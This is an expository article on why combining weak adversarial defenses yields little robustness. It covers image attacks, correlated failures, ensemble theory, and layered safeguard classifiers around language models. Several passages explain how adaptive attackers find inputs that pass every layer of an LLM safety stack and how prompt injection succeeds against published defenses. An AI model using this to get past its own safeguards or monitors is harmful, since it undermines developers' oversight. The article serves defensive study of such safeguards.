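# Why combining weak adversarial defenses does not yield a strong one

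## Adversarial examples, defenses and the ways of combining them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which train the model differently, clean its input, or flag suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. Most of these defenses stopped the attacks that existed when they came out, then failed against attackers who knew how they worked. An obvious response is to use several at once, in the hope that one catches what another misses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested that idea on image classifiers in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and found that it added little. The idea now matters beyond images, because the companies that build large language models protect them with several layers of safeguards.

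### One altered photograph

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern of noise, it labeled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the two pictures side by side, and a human reader cannot tell them apart. No color value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

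The noise worked because Goodfellow and colleagues calculated, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and moved it that way. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. Even a tiny $\epsilon$ can produce a large shift, because a modest color photograph has more than 100,000 values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues also drew attention to an earlier finding that matters for defenses, which is that the same adversarial example often fools models with different designs and different training data. This is called transfer.

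Distortion is the size of the change. The usual measure for images is the L2 distance between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, with every value scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$d(x',x) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Changing one grayscale pixel from black to white gives an L2 distortion of 1, as does changing 100 pixels by a tenth each. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, shifting every pixel by 0.05 gives 1.4. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, shifting every color value by one brightness step out of 255 gives about 0.22. The same distortion therefore means different things on different datasets. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also used two other measures, the number of changed pixels (L0) and the largest change to any one value (L∞), and noted that none of the three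 matches human perception perfectly.

How much an attacker can do also depends on access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's design and all its parameters, and in the 2017 study also had the details of the defense. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but can partly make up for this by training a substitute model, attacking it, and relying on the attack to transfer to the real one.

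### The optimization attack

Carlini and Wagner turned the search for an adversarial example into a minimization problem, and much of the later work on image defenses relies on their method. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$, still a valid image, that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$$

The first term is the squared distortion, which grows as the altered image moves away from the original and so keeps the search near it. The second term is a penalty for failing to fool the model. A classifier computes a raw score for each class before assigning a label, and the penalty is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the attacker's target class. Suppose the image shows a 7, the target is "3", and the scores are 9 for "7" and 4 for "3". The penalty is 5. As the search alters the image, the gap shrinks, and when "3" takes the lead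 the penalty reaches zero and stays there. From then on, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes, only the distance is left to minimize. In the untargeted version of the attack, any wrong label will do.

The constant $c$ sets the weight of the misclassification penalty relative to the distance term. With a very small $c$, the penalty hardly counts, and the search stays near the original image without fooling the classifier. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but with more distortion than necessary, because the penalty outweighed the distance term. They therefore looked for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each.

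The method adapts easily to defenses. An attacker facing several models can add one penalty for each and run the same search on the longer sum.

An attack that finds an adversarial example at some distortion sets an upper limit on the defense's robustness. If the attack finds none, the defense may be strong, or the search may have been poor. Only a mathematical proof can show that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, and Carlini and Wagner note that such proofs are much harder in practice than attacks.

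### Static and adaptive attackers

Researchers have more than once overestimated a defense because they searched poorly for adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time, so the 0.5% rate reflected the weakness of the older attacks at least as much as the strength of the defense.

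He et al. distinguish two kinds of attacker. A static attacker uses existing methods without accounting for any defense. An adaptive attacker knows which defense is in place and designs the attack to beat it. The adaptive attacker is strictly more powerful because it can also use any static attack.

The same gap between static and adaptive attacks appears with language models, where a static test is usually a fixed list of attack texts written before the defense existed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two kinds of attack for prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack against each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the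 time. The test used only 40 cases, chosen because the model was vulnerable on them, so the gap is more informative than either number alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found a much wider gap. Adaptive attacks beat 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, though the majority of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

An adaptive attack depends more on knowledge of the defense than on computing power. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defenses for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, describes an "adaptive but minimal" attacker who needed only to read the defense's specification, without running any optimization or querying the model. A defense that fails against such an attacker is weaker than one that fails only after days of computation.

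A defense counts as weak when an adaptive attacker can beat it with small distortion or, where distortion has no meaning, in few attempts. There is no agreed cutoff. For images, the natural comparison is with the undefended model, and a defense that barely raises the distortion an attacker needs adds little protection. A weak defense can still be useful against attackers who don't know about it, as distillation was.

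### Four ways to combine defenses

The simplest way to combine detectors is to reject an input if any one of them flags it. Suppose three detectors score an image −2, −1 and +0.3, and any score above zero means "adversarial". The system rejects the image because of the third score. This design appears strong because an attacker has to evade all three detectors at once. However, it can also reject more harmless inputs. If each detector wrongly rejects 2% of them, the three together reject between 2% and 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

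Members can instead vote, or the system can average their outputs. If three models give "panda" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.57, so the system still answers "panda" even though the third model has been fooled. The attacker no longer needs to fool every member, only enough of them to change the result. Some designs require more agreement. One defense in the 2017 study combined a generalist that recognizes all ten digits with specialists that each recognize a subset, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported in 2014 that plain averaging did not significantly reduce a model's vulnerability.

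A third approach passes the input through several transformations in series before the model classifies it. Suppose the first step rounds every pixel of a handwritten digit to pure black or pure white, and the second replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, the rounding step sets it back to 0. If the attacker raises it to 0.6, the rounding step turns it white, but the median step turns it back to black as long as its neighbors are black. To get through both steps, the attacker has to raise a whole clump of neighboring pixels past the halfway mark, which requires more distortion. Feature squeezing, another defense in the 2017 study, uses the same two transformations but is closer to a veto, because it runs them side by side and rejects the image if the model's outputs differ too much.

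Finally, the system can pick one member at random for each input. The attacker may know all the members but cannot know which one will answer. If an adversarial example fools two models out of three, it works two times in three. The protection shrinks quickly if the attacker can retry. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is about 96%.

### Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese model

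Stacking defenses is appealing in large part because it has a long record in safety engineering. The term "defense in depth" began with the French and German armies of the First World War, which replaced a single front line with a deep system of connected trenches. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock, engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military phrase "lines of defense" for their safety measures: trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a backup to the backup shutdown system. By 1965 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission had used the term "defense in depth" for civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

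Defense in depth involves more than having many layers. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) explains its three principles using pumps. Redundancy means having several pumps. Independence means giving each pump its own piping and compartment, so that one burst pipe or fire does not stop them all. Diversity means running some on electric motors and others on steam. Three identical pumps on one pipe are redundant, but neither independent nor diverse.

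The companion image is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each layer of protection to a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

Medicine adopted the model widely and also found its limits. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Labels on the X-ray, a mark on the skin and a last check of the records should each prevent it. But in an emergency, with an unconscious patient and a hurried team, all three can fail together for the same reason, which engineers call a common failure mode.

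*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) observes that the model draws attention "to randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". An adaptive attacker, unlike a leaking valve, searches for the one path through every barrier. The usual calculation of how rarely several layers fail at once therefore depends on whether a system faces random faults or an attacker.

### From images to prompts

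With a language model, the input is a prompt and the attacker wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. Defenses in this setting include filters that scan text for forbidden content, guard models (separate models that classify a prompt or response as harmful or harmless), and probes (small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations).

Developers usually arrange these components in a line. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) studies a layout in which an input classifier scores the prompt between 0 and 1, the model writes its response, and an output classifier scores the response. The user receives the response only if both scores stay below their thresholds. Either classifier can therefore veto a response, which can lead to over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that every stack they compared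 refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they considered too high for most real products. They cite both defense in depth and the Swiss cheese model as the reasoning for such designs. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had put layered safeguards of this kind around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

Distortion and access do not carry over neatly from images. Distortion stops being a meaningful measure, because an attacker can reword a request completely as long as the answer still serves the original purpose. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or attacker goals for which the attack works. Access becomes a matter of degree, and an attacker might have the weights of every component in the stack, see only whether each one accepts or rejects, learn which component blocked a request, or receive only a refusal from the whole system.

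The problem is otherwise much the same in structure, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) explicitly treats a safeguard stack as an ensemble of learned detectors, which makes the older work on images relevant again. Warren He and colleagues, all at the University of California, Berkeley, presented their paper at a USENIX security workshop in Vancouver in August 2017, when nearly every available defense was weak in the sense above. They asked whether a combination of such defenses would be significantly stronger than each of its members. If it were, a designer could build a strong defense out of many slightly effective ones instead of having to find a single strong one.

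## Why an attacker defeats the arithmetic of independent failures

The argument for stacking defenses multiplies their miss rates. If an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. A third filter of the same quality would bring the rate down to 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that attacks are chosen without regard to the defenses. Real defenses tend to fail on the same inputs, which raises the combined miss rate above 1%. An adaptive attacker searches for inputs on which all the defenses fail, so the 1% figure is nearly irrelevant to how often that attacker succeeds.

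### The joint failure rate of two layers

Suppose layer A fails on a share $p_1$ of inputs and layer B on a share $p_2$. The co-failure correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between the events "A fails" and "B fails". It is zero when the failures are independent and positive when they tend to coincide. An event with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations for the two layers. The share of inputs on which both fail is exactly

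$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The product $p_1 p_2$ is the joint failure rate under independence, as in the opening example, and the remaining term is the covariance of the two failures. If each layer fails 10% of the time, its failure indicator has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$. With $\rho = 0.6$, the joint failure rate is $0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.064$, or 6.4%, more than six times the rate under independence. Layer B stops 90% of attacks when tested alone, but only 36% of the attacks that have already passed layer A.

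Adding B still helps, because it lowers the failure rate from 10% to 6.4%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* makes the general point that a positive correlation shrinks the gain without removing it. An extra layer helps whenever it blocks anything the others let through.

If A fails 10% of the time and B fails 30%, the joint rate cannot exceed 10%, so the correlation $\rho$ cannot exceed about 0.51, even if B fails on every input that A misses. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore mean partial overlap for one pair of defenses and complete overlap for another. The formula assumes that both layers receive the same input, but in a pipeline where one layer rewrites the prompt, the next layer receives a different input.

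With three or more layers, knowing every pairwise correlation is not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. If three layers each fail half the time and every pair is independent, all three could fail together a quarter of the time or never.

### Diversity when nobody is attacking

Researchers who combine classifiers to improve ordinary accuracy have long wanted classifiers that make different mistakes. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles and Their Relationship with the Ensemble Accuracy*, compared ten measures of this diversity, including the correlation $\rho$ and the share of cases that two classifiers both get wrong. They also tested whether more diverse ensembles gained more from a majority vote.

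In simulated teams where all members were equally accurate and every pair was about equally dependent, the link was nearly perfect, with rank correlations above 0.93. It weakened without equal dependence. Across all 563 ways in which three classifiers could each get 18 of 30 objects right, most measures had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the accuracy of the vote. For 14,700 teams trained on real breast-cancer data, the correlations with the gain from majority voting were between 0.17 and 0.38.

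One of the 563 teams shows how a diversity measure can mislead. Its average pairwise correlation was slightly negative, which should be better than independence. Yet its majority vote got only 17 of the 30 objects right, fewer than any member alone, because on eight objects two wrong members outvoted the one that was right. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that designers are right to want diverse members but had no measure that reliably told them which team to build. Even this was an easy setting, since no attacker was trying to exploit the members' shared errors.

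### Why separate defenses fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem earlier. Some hoped that if two separate teams each wrote a program that failed once in a thousand uses, running both would cut failures to one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call such claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, the failures of separately written programs were strongly correlated, though the combined systems were still much more reliable, on average, than single programs.

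The correlation appears even if the two components never influence each other. All it takes is that some inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini work this out for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that detector A misses attack $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the chance that B misses it. Assume that for any one attack the two misses are independent. For an attack drawn at random from those that occur, with probability $P(x)$ each, the chance that both miss is

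$$\sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are skilled, and each of two detectors misses 2% of the crude attacks and 82% of the skilled ones. Each detector then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if the detectors fail independently within each kind of attack, both miss $0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2$, or about 6.8%, of all attacks, and the overall correlation between their failures is 0.64.

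Littlewood and Strigini conclude from this that detectors should be measured separately for each type of attack, because the two best detectors may not make the best pair. Suppose two types of attack are equally common. Detector A misses 2% of the first type and 20% of the second, B misses 4% and 20%, and C misses 30% and 2%. C is the worst on average. But if misses are independent within each type, A and B together miss 2% of attacks, while A and C together miss only 0.5%, because C rarely misses the type that A misses most often.

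They call this tailored diversity and distinguish it from isolation, which only keeps components from sharing causes of failure. Isolation can at best make failures independent. Tailoring could in principle bring the joint failure rate to zero, though they expect some attacks to succeed in practice.

How much redundancy helps also depends on the attack. Computers rely on the internet's 13 root name servers to look up web addresses, and any one of them can keep the service going. A fire or flood at one site barely changes the chance that the other twelve fail. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. But if all 13 share software with a flaw, the attacker could use it to break into every server with little extra effort.

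### The attacker chooses the input

The sum above weights each attack by how often it occurs, and the attackers control those weights, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge. If every attacker in the example with crude and skilled attacks switches to the skilled kind, the pair misses 67% of attacks instead of 6.8%, even though neither detector has changed.

An attacker who knows the defenses can go further and pick the single best input. The relevant quantity is then the maximum over the set $S$ of inputs available to the attacker, for example all images within a certain distortion of a given photograph:

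$$\max_{x \in S}\ \theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$$

Most detectors always give the same answer for the same input, so each $\theta$ is either 0 or 1. The maximum is 1 if any allowed input passes both layers and 0 otherwise. Neither the failure rates nor $\rho$ appears in the expression.

Even defenses that fail with perfect independence on ordinary traffic protect little against an attacker. Suppose a company tests two layers on 10,000 attack inputs. Each fails on 1,000 of them, and both fail on exactly 100, as independence predicts. An attacker needs only one of those 100 and can reuse it until someone blocks it.

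Finding no joint failures in the test would be more encouraging, but the test covers only a tiny part of what the attacker can try. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 color values. Leaving each value alone or moving it one brightness step up or down gives about $10^{1466}$ different images, none with an L2 distortion above 0.22. If both layers failed on one in a trillion of these, a random test would almost certainly miss all the failures, and an optimizer would still have a vast number to find. There may also be no joint failures at all, but we can't tell the two cases apart from a measured failure rate.

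Reliability engineering has less of this problem because its models assume a fixed distribution of demands, even if nobody knows it exactly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* treats this difference as the point where the analogy with redundant machinery fails, and recommends reporting any diversity figure together with the attacker that produced it.

### A geometric sketch

An idealized example with made-up detectors roughly illustrates how much extra work a second detector causes an attacker.

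We can treat an input as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. A linear detector multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total is on the wrong side of a cutoff. Its boundary is a flat surface, so the shortest path across it is perpendicular to it. Suppose two such detectors both flag an input, and each boundary is a distance $d$ away. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the shortest paths across the two boundaries.

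The cheapest single shift that evades both detectors points halfway between these directions. A shift of length $s$ along that line moves the input $s\cos(\theta/2)$ toward each boundary. It reaches both when

$$s = \frac{d}{\cos(\theta/2)} = d\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\cos\theta}}$$

| Angle between escape directions | Shift needed to evade both |
|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | $d$ |
| 60° | $1.15d$ |
| 90° (right angle) | $1.41d$ |
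| 120° | $2d$ |
| 150° | $3.86d$ |
| 180° (opposed) | impossible |

A second detector adds nothing to the required shift if its direction is aligned with the first's, and 41% if the two are at right angles. With $J$ detectors at right angles to one another, the required shift is $d\sqrt{J}$ by Pythagoras' theorem, so four detectors double it and a hundred multiply it by ten. The shift grows more slowly than $J$ because one diagonal move makes progress against every detector at once.

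If harmful inputs scatter around a typical one in a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, the scores of two detectors at right angles are statistically independent. Ten such detectors that each miss 10% of harmful inputs would together miss one random harmful input in ten billion. But an attacker has to move the typical harmful input only 3.16 times as far to evade all ten as to evade one.

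A stack gets much stronger when the angle between its detectors is well above 90°, so that a change that helps an input evade one detector makes another more likely to flag it. Detectors that look at unrelated features don't achieve this, because they are only at right angles. But exactly opposed detectors are less useful than the table suggests. In the linear case, no input passes both A and B, so the stack rejects everything, including harmless inputs. A useful stack has to accept some inputs, and its strength depends on how much a harmful input must change to be accepted and whether it is still harmful after that change.

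Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the angle at the starting point describes only small shifts. A gap that both detectors share may be much closer or much farther away than the formula predicts. Models trained on similar data may also have similar weaknesses, which would make the angle small. Adversarial examples transfer between models, which suggests that they do, and He and colleagues later found transfer between detectors too.

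The distances are rarely equal either. If two boundaries at right angles are 1 and 3 units away, evading both takes $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} = 3.16$ units, about 5% more than evading the stronger detector alone. The sketch also assumes that the attacker knows both directions. An attacker who sees only rejections may need many attempts to find a shift that a white-box attacker could calculate.

### When the costs do add up

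The square root comes from measuring the perturbation by L2 distortion. Suppose each detector reads its own separate set of pixels, and evading it requires changing ten of them by 0.1. Evading five detectors instead of one then requires changing five times as many pixels, but the largest change to any one pixel is still 0.1.

Spam filtering is closer to the counting case, because the spammer has to remove or disguise particular words and other signs of spam. Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, defined a classifier's "hardness of evasion" as the smallest number of features an attacker must change, averaged over malicious inputs. When several classifiers read separate features and any one of them can reject an input, the attacker has to change enough features to get past each classifier that would reject it, so the total is the sum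 of the changes needed for each.

They tested this on SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that scores each email on several hundred yes-or-no tests. They compared one linear classifier that used all the tests with groups of three and ten classifiers that split the tests among them. The results come from 55,419 emails:

| Design | Features to change | Spam missed | Legitimate email rejected |
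|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1.37 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Three classifiers | 3.01 | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Ten classifiers | 3.25 | 5.7% | 1.0% |

Using three classifiers more than doubled the attacker's work, but going from three to ten added very little. The stacked filters also made more mistakes on email that nobody had altered to fool them. Three changes is still not many, and the measure treats every feature as equally hard to change. So the experiment supports stacking as a way to make evasion harder, though probably not hard enough to stop a determined spammer.

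The follow-up *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) examined whether combining classifiers might help in another way, by spreading weight more evenly across features. Suppose an email contains six suspicious signs, one worth 5 points and the others 1 point each, and the filter rejects at 6 points. Removing the heavy sign cuts the score from 10 to 5, so the email gets through. If the same 10 points were spread evenly, the spammer would have to remove three signs. The study tested whether two standard methods of building ensembles would even out the weights. Bagging trains each member on a random resample of the training emails, and the random subspace method trains each member on a random subset of the features. In the group's 2010 spam-filter tests, filters with more even weights usually lost accuracy more slowly as the attacker changed more features,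 although the benefit depended on the method and its settings. In these ensembles the benefit comes from averaging the weights, so the attacker still faces a single linear filter.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People who say that two defenses "fail together" can mean quite different things. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* separates three of them for attacks on language models:

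- **Co-vulnerability** is about goals. An attacker works on each defense separately, with inputs designed for that defense. The question is whether the same goals are reachable past both.
- **Co-failure** is about inputs. Both defenses see the same prompt, and the question is whether both let it through. The formula with $\rho$ describes this quantity.
- **The assembled-stack residual** is what an attacker achieves against the complete system, with all its layers running.

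Because researchers usually test defenses one at a time, they can easily measure co-vulnerability and then describe it as co-failure. An earlier version of that study did this, describing defenses as failing "on the same inputs" when the inputs were different by construction.

Some invented cases show why none of the three can replace another. Each has ten harmful goals and 100 prompts that both layers receive.

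| Case | Goals reachable past both layers, attacked separately | Shared prompts that pass both | Goals reachable past the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts beat each layer, and a new kind of prompt beats both | 10 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Different prompts beat each layer, and nothing beats both | 10 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| Many of the same prompts beat both layers | 10 of 10 | 30 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
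| Layer B blocks everything when tested alone, but accepts text that layer A has rewritten | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 10 of 10 |

Each of the lower rows differs from the top row in only one column, so no two of the quantities determine the third. For example, tests of the separate layers give identical results in the top two rows, but one stack fails on every goal and the other on none.

The last row is possible only because layer A changes what layer B sees. If every layer accepts or rejects the original prompt, any prompt that beats the stack also beats each layer. A perfect attacker could then never reach more goals against the stack than against each layer alone. Real attackers search imperfectly, so an attack on the stack sometimes finds a prompt that the separate attacks missed. A composed estimate, calculated from tests of one layer at a time, can therefore be too high or too low. Researchers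 have since measured co-failure between real safeguards and compared composed estimates with attacks on the whole stack.

### How false alarms accumulate

False alarms add up when any layer in a stack can reject an input. If five detectors each wrongly reject 2% of harmless inputs, and their mistakes are independent, the stack rejects $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%, of those inputs. Ten such detectors reject 18.3%. Littlewood and Strigini note the same trade-off in intrusion detection, where every added detector brings more false alarms along with extra coverage.

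Correlation between detectors reduces the number of harmless inputs they reject. Two independent detectors that each reject 2% of harmless inputs together reject 3.96%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, the formula for joint failures gives an overlap of 1.2% and a total of 2.8%. A designer therefore wants detectors that disagree about attacks but agree about harmless inputs. This is hard to arrange because design differences that make detectors disagree about attacks can also make them disagree about harmless inputs.

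The alternative is to make each detector more lenient. To keep the total false alarm rate at 2% with five independent detectors, each may wrongly reject only 0.4% of harmless inputs. Suppose that scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless inputs, and that a single detector set to 2% false alarms misses 10% of harmful inputs. At 0.4% it misses about 25%. Five such detectors together still miss only about 0.1% of harmful inputs that arrive at random, compared with 10% for the single detector at 2%.

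An adaptive attacker benefits from the more lenient cutoffs, because each one is now only 0.69 widths of the bell curve from the typical harmful input, down from 1.28. With five detectors at right angles, the shortest way past all of them is $0.69 \times \sqrt{5}$, or about 1.5 widths. For the same number of false alarms, the stack lets through about a hundred times fewer random harmful inputs than the single detector, but the attacker has to move the typical harmful input only about 20% further to get it through.

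## What can be proved about voting and randomized ensembles

The geometric sketch in the previous section assumed detectors with flat boundaries. Some limits on combined classifiers need no such assumption and hold for any members, including neural networks. Researchers usually express these limits in terms of adversarial risk, the share of inputs that an attacker can make a classifier get wrong without exceeding an allowed distortion. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, use a definition that also covers classifiers with a random element:

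$$\eta(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \Pr\big(f(x+\delta) \neq y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label and $S$ the set of allowed changes. For each input, the attacker picks the change $\delta$ most likely to cause an error, and the risk $\eta$ is the average of these error probabilities over inputs. For a deterministic classifier, $\eta$ is the share of inputs on which some allowed change causes an error. If the classifier is randomized, the attacker knows the probabilities but must pick $\delta$ before the random draw. An input on which the best change causes an error with probability 2/3 therefore counts as two thirds of an error.

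Robust accuracy is $1-\eta$. Attacks give only an upper limit on it, and calculating it exactly is hard. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proved that checking a set of classifiers against an attacker who also randomizes is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large cases.

The theory compares averaging ensembles with randomized ensembles, which choose one member for each query with fixed probabilities and so need no more computation per query than a single classifier.

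### When a random draw between two classifiers helps

For an ensemble of two classifiers, A and B, every input falls into one of five groups. The invented figures below show two pairs of classifiers that are equally robust when tested individually.

| What the attacker can do to an image | Little transfer | Much transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fool A or B, but never both with the same change | 30% | 4% |
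| Fool both with a single change | 20% | 46% |
| Fool only A | 10% | 10% |
| Fool only B | 5% | 5% |
| Fool neither | 35% | 35% |
| **Adversarial risk of A alone** | 60% | 60% |
| **Adversarial risk of B alone** | 55% | 55% |
| **Adversarial risk of a fifty-fifty draw** | 42.5% | 55.5% |

The draw gains only from the first group, where the attacker has to choose one member to fool and fails half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that randomizing helps if and only if the size of this group, $g$, is larger than the difference between the two risks. In that case, even odds are best, and the risk is $(\eta_A + \eta_B - g)/2$. Otherwise the designer should always use the more robust member. In the right-hand column the group is 4% and the difference is 5 points, so B alone does better than the draw. The more adversarial examples transfer between the members, the smaller the group gets.

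### Bounds for any number of members

Sort $M$ classifiers by adversarial risk from lowest to highest, so that $\eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$. Whatever the probabilities of the draw, the risk $\eta$ of the randomized ensemble satisfies

$$\min_{k}\ \frac{\eta_k}{k}\ \le\ \eta\ \le\ \eta_M$$

The upper bound means that a randomized ensemble is never worse than its worst member. A member can only fail on inputs where it is vulnerable, so a member with risk $\eta_i$ that is drawn with probability $\alpha_i$ adds at most $\alpha_i\eta_i$ to the ensemble's risk. The total is at most a weighted average of the members' risks, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

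For the lower bound, suppose the ensemble draws evenly from $k$ members. The attacker can target the weakest member on every input where that member is vulnerable, and will succeed at least one time in $k$. The weakest of any $k$ members has a risk of at least $\eta_k$, so the ensemble's risk is at least $\eta_k/k$. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that drawing members with unequal probabilities cannot bring the risk below the smallest value of $\eta_k/k$ over all $k$ either.

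With risks of 30%, 40% and 90%, the three values are 30%, 20% and 30%. The best possible ensemble ignores the third classifier, draws evenly from the other two and has a risk of 20%. It reaches that figure only if the second classifier is vulnerable on every input where the first is, and no single change fools both. If they were vulnerable on different inputs, the attacker could target the vulnerable classifier each time and never have to choose between the two.

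If every member is fully broken, every $\eta_k$ is 1 and the lower bound becomes $1/M$. Ten broken classifiers could in principle make an ensemble that an attacker fools only 10% of the time. This requires that no change the attacker can make to any input fools two of them at once. If every input has a change that fools six of the ten, choosing among them uniformly at random gives a risk of at least 60%. Adversarial risk also counts only one attempt per input, so it understates the success of an attacker who can retry.

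Adding a broken classifier to a decent one often does not help. A second member can lower the risk only if its own risk is less than twice that of the first. If the first has a risk of 38%, a fully broken second member cannot help, however different its weaknesses are. At least two broken partners would be needed, because $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of members, is below 38% only when $M$ is at least 3.

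### Averaging and voting

Averaging has no upper bound of this kind. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two inputs, $(-1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, both in class 1. Classifier A adds the two coordinates, classifier B subtracts the second from the first, and each predicts class 1 if its result is zero or more. A's scores are $+1$ and $-3$, and B's are $-3$ and $+1$, so each classifies one input correctly, even after small changes to the inputs. The average score is $-1$ on both inputs, so the averaging ensemble gets both wrong even without an attack.

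The same can happen when all members are robust. Suppose there are ten equally common images and ten classifiers. Each classifier gives the correct label a score of $+1$ on nine images and $-10$ on the remaining one, which differs for each classifier. Suppose also that no allowed change to an image moves a score by more than 0.5. Each member then has an adversarial risk of 10%, and so does a random draw from them. But the scores on every image add up to $9 - 10 = -1$, so the average is wrong on all ten. The example requires members that are very confident when they are wrong, which is common for neural networks on adversarial examples.

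A majority vote would get all ten images right, because it ignores confidence. An attacker has to fool at least half of the members with the same change to beat a vote, so the vote's risk is at most twice the members' average risk, or 20% in this example. This limit is useless when every member is fully broken, but the best case for a vote is still better than the best case for a random draw. If three broken classifiers never shared a successful change, no attacker could beat their vote, while a random draw from them would fail a third of the time.

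Averaging can still help in practice. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests on CIFAR-10, averaging four individually robust networks raised robust accuracy from 48.7% to 52.15%. A randomized ensemble of four reached 52.13% with a quarter of the computation. Across three network designs, their randomized ensembles gained about 3 to 5 points over a single model. They also note that one larger model can match the averaging ensemble with the same amount of computation.

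### The case for randomizing

A well-known theorem seems more encouraging. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that for any fixed classifier, some randomized pair of classifiers has a lower risk under attack than that classifier alone. The pair uses the original classifier most of the time and otherwise uses a second one that is the best possible response to the optimal attack on the first.

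A small set of points illustrates the idea. An attacker can push eight of them across the boundary of an ordinary classifier. Moving the boundary stops five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. Choosing at random between two boundaries leaves two attacks that always work and nine that work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

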